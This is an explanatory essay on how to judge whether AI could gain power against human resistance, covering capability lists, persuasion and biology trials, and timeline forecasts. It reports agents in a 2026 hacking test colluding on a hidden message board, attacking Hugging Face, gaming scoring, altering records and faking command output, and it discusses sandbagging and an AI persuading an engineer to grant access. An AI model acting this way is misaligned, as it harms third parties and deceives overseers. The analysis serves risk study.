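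Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a lower bar of three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. The second is agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A chatbot that writes a business plan on request is planning in this sense only if it is using the plan to achieve something. The third is strategic awareness, which means planning with a model of the world good enough to predict, about as well as people can, what would happen if the system got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith treats the three properties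 as closer to necessary than sufficient, since some systems with all three might not be very threatening.

AI companies' lists also cover what a model could help people do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The 2023 version also tracked persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI says it now tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Slow shifts in public opinion might fail that last condition. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has a second group of categories for risks it does not yet understand or measure well. These include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps the copies running, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests.

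| Ability | Bostrom | Carlsmith | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion | Not tracked |
| Hacking | Hacking | Hacking | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Science and weapons | Technology research | Scientific research, engineering | Chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats | Biological and chemical |
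| Improving AI | Intelligence amplification | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | AI self-improvement |
| Strategy | Strategising | Strategy, planning, strategic awareness | Not listed | Not listed |
| Making money | Economic productivity | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Acting without people | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Model autonomy | Autonomous replication, not yet tracked |

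Anthropic has a similar policy, with thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy in February.

None of these lists includes predicting which films a person will like, but three of the four in the table include influencing people. One could argue that a system that can't predict film preferences would also be poor at influencing people, and experiments on persuasion can test that directly.

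The lists are informed guesses, because nobody has seen an AI overcome determined human opposition on a large scale. Their overlap is weaker support than it looks, since Carlsmith had read Bostrom and the companies' staff had presumably read both. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He points out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without a large gain in power, and suggests that the difference between a supercomputer and a person might be like that between an elephant and a mouse.

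### Weakest links and strongest links

A list of abilities leaves open whether a system would need all of them or only one. Suppose a plan calls on five abilities. A system's chance of performing well enough is 0.95 for two of them, 0.9 for another two and 0.1 for the last. These figures are invented. If the plan needs all five, and the chances are independent:

chance of success = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.07

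The five figures average 0.76, which would look impressive in a table of benchmark scores, but the plan fails 93% of the time because the weakest ability limits it. Perfecting the other four would raise the chance of success only to 0.10, while improving the weakest from 0.1 to 0.8 would raise it to 0.58. Improving the weakest would raise the average only to 0.90, so someone watching average scores could easily miss how much the chance of success had risen.

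If any one of the five abilities is enough for the plan to succeed, the strongest ones decide the result. The plan then fails only if all five fail:

chance of success = 1 − (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99998

Here the weak ability hardly matters. A burglar who can pick any lock doesn't need to be good at climbing through windows.

Abilities can also partly substitute for one another. Suppose the plan needs all five abilities, but when the weakest one fails, the system has an even chance of getting the same result another way, such as by paying someone. The step that relies on the weakest ability then succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the whole plan succeeds 40% of the time.

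Repeated attempts can make even the 7% plan dangerous. Ten independent attempts, with no penalty for failure, give a 53% chance of at least one success. If each failure has an even chance of leading people to shut the system down for good, the chance of success falls to about 14%. If failure carries no penalty but the 0.1 is the chance that the system has the missing ability at all, the chance of success is about 10%, because repeating the plan will not supply that ability. A system that learned from its failures could do better than 53%.

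A real attempt to take power would probably involve all of these patterns. Hacking and making money are both ways to get resources, so a system strong at one could be weaker at the other. Strategy is harder to replace, because a system needs strategy to notice what it lacks and choose a substitute.

### Working round a weakness

Sceptics sometimes argue that an AI that can't run a restaurant could hardly seize power. This is a good argument if every ability is necessary to seize power. A restaurant manager has to find suppliers, keep staff and notice problems, for months, with few quick checks on whether a decision was right. Seizing power would require many of the same abilities, while people tried to prevent it and looked for whatever the system did badly. If it relied on data centres, for example, they could cut the electricity, and restoring it would take physical work. In June 2026 the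 newsletter Import AI argued that the arrival of AI able to sustain itself without people depends on humanoid robots.

The opposing argument is that a system could work around its gaps. A general can seize a country without knowing how to run its restaurants, and an AI with money could hire a manager or use a specialised tool for work it does badly. Carlsmith allows for this by letting the system with advanced capability consist of many smaller systems working together. Suppose one system has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at hacking and a 0.1 chance at persuasion, and another has the reverse. Either alone has a 0.09 chance of carrying out a plan that needs both, but together they have a 0.81 chance if they can hand work to each other without loss. Bostrom adds that a system might build the skills it lacks, for instance by using strong AI research skills to give itself social skills.

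Copies of a model are less useful than tools or hired people for supplying an ability it lacks. A thousand copies can do more work and make more attempts, but they are likely to share the model's blind spots. Hired people can have the missing skills, but the AI would have to choose and supervise them, which is much of a restaurant manager's job. An AI with harmful aims would also have to keep them from becoming suspicious.

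The reason for the restaurant's failure therefore matters more than the failure itself. If the AI failed because it could not carry plates, it could pay someone to carry them. If it forgot its own decisions after a week, or kept trusting a supplier who cheated it, the same fault would probably ruin its dealings with anyone it hired. Weaknesses that an AI cannot overcome by hiring people are much better evidence that it is not yet dangerous.

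### Biology: expert answers and novice hands

The person using a model can be the weak link. By mid-2025, models had outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and finding faults in experiments. If those scores were a good guide to danger, beginners with such a model should have done far better in a laboratory than beginners without one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had ordinary internet access, and the other 77 had internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,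 with the safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). In a separate survey, biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it. That would have been about nine people without AI, which was not far off, and about 21 with AI, which was much too high.

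The results for single tasks fit the weakest-link pattern. Among people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, one of the three central tasks, compared with 55% of those without. Few people in either group completed the other two. For one of these, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the participants may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual work better by watching than by reading.

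The models may still have helped. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and a pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks.

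The trial is good evidence that models with expert-level test scores did not turn beginners into competent virologists in 2025. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, when models are better and more people know how to use them. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it to estimate the worst case. Trained biologists could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the results are little evidence about the state programmes that concern Anthropic.

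### Persuasion in an experiment and in ordinary use

Persuasion is the listed ability closest to recommending films, since both involve influencing what a person chooses. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In typed conversations about British policy, each persuader tried to move a stranger towards a given position. The debaters could choose the issues, prepare for weeks and win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

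The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the AI still did better. When the AI had to write replies of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, as the debaters did, it performed no better than the coached debaters.

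The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver. It normally wrote almost 300 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but it made only about 12 claims when slowed down. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This kind of persuasion probably requires little knowledge of the individual. A model that can't predict which films someone would enjoy can still give them more arguments for a policy than they can answer, so bad film suggestions are poor evidence that AI can't influence people.

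AI also did better than professional fundraisers when real money was involved. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Conversations with the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, while conversations with AI raised it by about 21 pence. The fundraisers normally speak to people, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

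Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

The people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation with someone who wanted to change their mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to it. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 people used for everyday purposes for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation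 at the end.

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034. On a ballot question, these would correspond to shifts of about 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. The open-conversation result was about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12% of its range. This agrees well with the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI moved opinion on British policies by 13 points out of 100.

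Hidden persuasion did so little partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people never saw a mention of basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many openings and later added features to encourage economic discussion. Even among people who did have at least one persuasive conversation because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212.

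Timing probably accounts for some of the rest. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many people had seen the hidden arguments days or weeks before the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of a conversation's effect eventually disappears. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of a persuasive conversation was 0.14, though the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

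A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with these restrained instructions, people rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's persuasive ability has had effects in the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies can use it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that turning this ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

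These results are more reassuring about elections than about an AI trying to escape human control. Such an AI might only need to persuade one engineer to give it access to a computer, rather than shift the views of millions of people by one percentage point, and it could choose the engineer and the moment. Neither experiment tested this. The engineer would have more to lose than a survey participant and might be on guard, so success in the experiments does not show that the AI would persuade the engineer.

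### The break-in at Hugging Face

The biology and persuasion experiments each tested a single ability. In July 2026, AI agents combined several abilities in an attack on a real company. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, each in its own isolated environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found in the records. Over seven days, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model.

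The agents divided up the work. One passed its results to an agent with a larger budget, and that agent then organised much of the research into cheating. Some ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the test was scored. When one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds were using it within hours.

Most of the agents failed to find a way in, but one success was enough for all of them. Agents could also build on what others had posted, so their attempts were not independent. A tester who had measured the average success of a single isolated agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

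The incident is much weaker evidence that the agents could pursue a goal against serious resistance. Their aims were narrow. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring software worked so they could trick it. They also tried to hide their cheating by altering the records of what they had done, but the investigators did not see them change the original transcripts. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of a command, and the fakes the investigators saw were trials that were easy to spot. Agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

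The investigation covered only the week that OpenAI defined as relevant, and it did not examine how well the safeguards worked. It therefore can't show how the agents would have fared against defenders who knew about them and were trying to stop them, which would be the best evidence of how close the agents came to dangerous optimisation.

### Severe harm from a narrow tool

A tool can contribute to severe harm without being able to plan, persuade or make money, because a person can do those things. Suppose the five abilities in the earlier example belong to a criminal group that is good at four of them and has a 0.1 chance of managing the fifth. A tool that raises the fifth to 0.8 raises the group's chance of success from 7% to 58%, even if it can do nothing else. It therefore makes sense for companies to track help with weapons and hacking separately from general capability. In 2026 OpenAI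 said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the higher of the two levels in its framework. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level.

An AI tool can sometimes be dangerous just because it is cheap. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the example of fraudulent emails written for a particular victim. A human criminal might spend hours or days researching one person, which is worthwhile only if the victim is rich. Carlini argues that a language model could do the same work for a tiny fraction of the cost, so criminals could target almost everyone, even if the emails were no better than a skilled criminal's.

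Carlini also points out that different harms require different levels of ability. In March 2025 he thought mass fraud would need models not much better than those available then, mass surveillance slightly better ones, and mass unemployment considerably better ones. An AI that overpowered humanity would have to be far more capable. A system can therefore be capable enough to cause one of these harms while far from capable enough to cause another.

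A narrow system might gain a great deal of power by itself. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* imagined an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it came to own a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would first close the electronic markets and make people trade in person, on paper. This reply is persuasive if people notice in time and can agree to act, since the trading system has no way to stop them, but less so if the system's owners are powerful and want it to continue.

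### Ability and inclination

A system that could do great harm might never try to, and Carlsmith treats the ability and the attempt as separate questions. In 2021 he gave a probability of about 65% that systems with his three properties would become possible and affordable by 2070, but only about 5% that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by then in a way that amounted to an existential catastrophe. These figures imply a risk of about 8% if such systems become possible and affordable. That risk depends on whether people would build and use them, whether they would seek power, and whether anyone could stop them. He later raised the 5% estimate to more than 10%.

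Experiments can also separate ability from inclination. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told several leading models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with almost 4,000 Americans. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for the conspiracies. It was a powerful model that could probably have promoted them as effectively as the others did, so its refusals are evidence about its inclination, not its ability.

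A model can understand what people want and still not do it. METR (2025) examined the written reasoning of models that had cheated in its tests and found that they knew their users did not want them to. According to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies after the attack on Hugging Face to investigate the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training had produced them.

A model's inclinations are also easier to change than its abilities. A user can give a compliant model a harmful goal in one sentence, and someone with a copy of a model's weights can often train it not to refuse. A refusal is therefore better evidence of safety when the developer controls access to the model than when anyone can download it.

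Even a very rare inclination can matter when a model runs often enough. If a model attempts something harmful in one run out of every 100,000, most safety tests would never detect it, but a million runs a day would produce about ten attempts daily. If each attempt independently has a 7% chance of success and failed attempts go unpunished, at least one of the ten is more likely than not to succeed.

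## What forecasters use to judge the distance to advanced AI

Nobody has seen an AI pursue a goal successfully against serious human resistance, so forecasters have no earlier cases to extrapolate from. Most instead forecast a milestone they expect to bring many of the dangerous abilities, such as AI that outperforms people at every task or AI that can replace a company's human researchers. They start from something they can measure now, such as a test score or the price of computing, and assume a link between it and the milestone. That assumption usually affects the predicted date more than the measurement does.

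### Surveys and lists of milestones

Expert surveys assume that people who build AI can tell how far it has to go. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group's combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group's gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how the questions were worded. The answers also change quickly, as a survey one year earlier had put the first date at 2060.

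Concrete milestones are easier to score. In a 2016 version of the survey, the median researcher expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and to take several decades to routinely prove theorems fit for leading mathematics journals. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by 2023. Given OpenAI's hundreds of new results in October 2026, the mathematics milestone has probably arrived decades early or is close. The researchers got the order right but expected both milestones too late. Even correct forecasts for every milestone would not give a date for general ability, because someone would still have to decide which milestones add up to it.

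### Comparing computers with the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid relying on experts' impressions. Her report on "biological anchors" assumes that the computation behind human intelligence is a guide to how much it would take to train an equally capable AI. She used an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person of 32 has lived for about a billion seconds, so one lifetime of learning takes:

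10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to figures in between, based on how much computation it might take to train a neural network as powerful as the brain. She then forecast when someone could afford that much computation, given trends in prices, spending and algorithms. Her median forecast for AI that would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did was about 2050.

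The range covers 17 powers of ten. If the computation that developers can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year, crossing the range takes 17 years. At threefold a year, it takes about 36. The growth rate therefore matters as much as the biology, and it is also what the forecast got most clearly wrong. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every 2.5 years cuts the requirement 16-fold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold.

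In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Google's language model PaLM, published that April, had already passed the lifetime figure, taking about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly twenty times the lifetime figure. Neither model transformed the world, but Cotra had given that figure little weight. Her prediction that more computation would keep making models more capable has proved much more accurate than her dates.

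### Extending a capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures models directly, and a forecaster can extend its trend line to guess how good next year's models will be. But nobody knows which score would mean that AI can replace a research team, or whether any score would.

Analysts can also disagree about the recent trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose index score seemed to jump far above the earlier trend in the spring of 2026. It suggests that the model may have been larger than usual for its date, in which case later models would return to a slower pace, and that Anthropic's internal benchmarks may have inflated the score. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a chart by Naam that puts the same model close to the existing trend. Much of this disagreement is about how to convert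 a company's own scores to the public scale.

### Extending the time horizon

METR's time horizons have units that people understand, which makes them popular with forecasters. The longest is now 27 hours at 50% success, while someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. The horizon therefore has to double 2.6 times to reach a working month:

number of doublings = log₂(167 ÷ 27) = 2.6

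At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, this takes about 9 months, until late summer 2027. At a doubling time of 7 months, METR's original estimate for the years up to 2025, it takes about 18 months.

Both dates assume that success half the time is good enough and that tests are as hard as real work. Naam estimated that the 80% horizon for work at OpenAI was 33 times shorter than on METR's tests. Closing that gap takes five more doublings, or about 18 months at the faster rate. The table applies his ratio at both success rates, although he estimated it only for 80%.

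| What must last a working month | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on METR's tests | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 80% horizon on METR's tests | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 50% horizon in real work | 7.7 | 28 months | 54 months |
| 80% horizon in real work | 10.0 | 36 months | 70 months |

The dates range from 2027 to 2032, although every row starts from the same METR results. If METR's starting figure were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates would move by only about four months at the faster rate. They depend mainly on the doubling time, the required reliability and the gap between tests and real work. They also assume that the trend will continue for up to ten more doublings.

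A working month (167 hours) is also an arbitrary target. Cotra argues that long projects are usually bundles of shorter ones, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size moving if some of them manage the others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that workers can do without seeing the whole might take two months. If it does work, a one-month horizon is more than AI needs. But if most of the difficulty is in choosing what to work on, even a much longer horizon might not be enough.

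The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress in 2025, has had to choose such a target. Its researchers forecast an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought this would require from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August the researchers were looking for other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

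### Measuring the speed-up of AI research

Extending a trend assumes that the forces behind it stay the same. If AI does more of the work of AI research, progress could accelerate and the extrapolated dates would be too late. Forecasters therefore try to measure how much AI already speeds up the people who build it.

Their preferred method in August used this speed-up directly. It assumes that the gain over working without AI, the speed-up minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

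months to go = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present coding speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. With a present speed-up of 1.2, it would arrive a year later.

The current speed-up from AI is hard to establish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the figure still implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), the median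 participant thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and its speed by a factor of 3. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its whole staff work four times as fast.

Controlled trials would be better evidence than opinions, but they have become harder to run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time taken for each task no longer shows how much faster the developers work.

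### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, a small METR team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

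The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

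METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust the judgment of people who had unusual access and took no payment from Anthropic, but who were themselves unsure.

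METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

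A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She now works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra progress:

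required speed-up of methods = 1 + 1 ÷ (share of past progress that came from methods)

Methods must now improve three times as fast if they supplied half of past progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so if experiments and labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. She then raises her estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

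Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which fits the estimate. But the estimate uses a square because it assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for two-thirds, the range would be roughly 3 to 5 before the final adjustment. The estimate also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling.

### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

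Both findings could be true. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or its index may respond more to the kinds of task on which AI has improved fastest. Google DeepMind assessed itself, while METR is independent but could publish only part of its case. Outsiders would need the same index applied in the same way to both companies to compare them properly.

Google DeepMind's message soon changed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview published on 29 November in which the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. Here the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, rather than the runaway loop it usually suggests. AI could have helped a great deal with the latest models without making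 the index rise faster, for example if progress would otherwise have slowed. An executive's general remark is also weaker evidence than a measured trend, though Kavukcuoglu may know of gains since October.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. The forecasters also now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

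They convert METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about what one gets by raising 2 to the power of 0.8. The same calculation with METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 gives only about 1.3. They then forecast the researcher milestone in several ways:

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
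| Extend Anthropic's record of automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The agreement among the five forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's interpretation of it. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or METR overestimated it, several of the dates are too early. The full model's forecast is later when it includes an estimate that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May. The researchers published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

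Their model had also forecast the present poorly. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given a less than 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. Either the model badly underestimated how fast AI would start to help, or METR's estimate is too high and the new forecasts are based on a mistake.

Sentinel, a forecasting group that monitors large-scale risks, also moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026).

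### The sceptical case

Marcus objects that forecasts based on time horizons set a low bar by requiring success only half the time, use only software tasks, and assume that doubling will continue, which it rarely does. He gives the example of a baby that doubles its weight in four months but does not keep growing at that rate.

The reliability objection can be expressed as a delay in when models reach a given task length. Assuming METR's usual slope, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about 54 minutes at 95% and 8 minutes at 99%. If all these horizons double every 3.6 months, models would reach any given task length about 28 months later at 99% success than at 50%. That is a long time for a company that wants to sell an unsupervised product, but 99% reliability would still be achievable. Marcus is right, though, that nobody has measured progress at 95% or 99% well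 enough to know whether it is as fast as progress at 50%.

Marcus's objection about endless doubling applies to every exponential trend, but it gives no date for this one to slow. The horizon needs fewer than three more doublings to reach a month on METR's tests, and ten under the most demanding assumptions in the table. A forecaster who expects the trend to slow has to explain why that would happen before the horizon reaches a month. Marcus mentions shortages of energy and chips, and methods that depend on automatic checks. The dependence on checks seems more serious, because models are weakest on judgment tasks and the extrapolation is only right if they can do a month of varied work.

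A deeper objection is that human time is a poor unit of difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis argue that songwriting has no obvious place on the chart, because Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon while Leonard Cohen worked on *Hallelujah* on and off for years. They conclude that the chart can't support predictions about AI in general. Their argument is convincing outside software, where METR itself found very different horizons, but it goes too far within software, since Nguyen and Fithian's separate measure of model ability closely matched METR's.

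Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor doubt that even an accurate capability forecast would let us predict when society will change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to build useful products, learn to rely on them and reorganise their work. This is a strong reason to doubt that mass unemployment will soon follow a benchmark result. It applies less to AI research inside a company like Anthropic, which can start using a new model the day it is ready.

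Kapoor is also unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, he welcomed METR's new tests of judgment but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. The AI Futures forecasts depend on this kind of ability, since their milestone requires AI with better research judgment than the best people.

### How past forecasts have fared

On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Less than two months later she called this much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon, if it could still be measured, would exceed 100 hours by December.

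METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess, but METR had changed its tasks, and the new ones are harder. Growth from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean doubling about every eight months, which is less than half the pace that Kinniment and colleagues report. The new tasks may therefore produce shorter horizons than the old ones did, or the February estimate, which had a very wide interval, may have been too high. Cotra's March guess could still be right on the original tasks.

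Forecasting tournaments provide cleaner tests, because the organisers fix the questions and scoring in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on political and economic questions. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Models reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

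Those results cover predictions about exams, and the institute found little relation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how much danger they expected from AI. Someone who foresaw the mathematics scores may still be wrong about whether AI will escape human control.

More recent forecasts show a similar bias. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with the predictions of several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and experts did better. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

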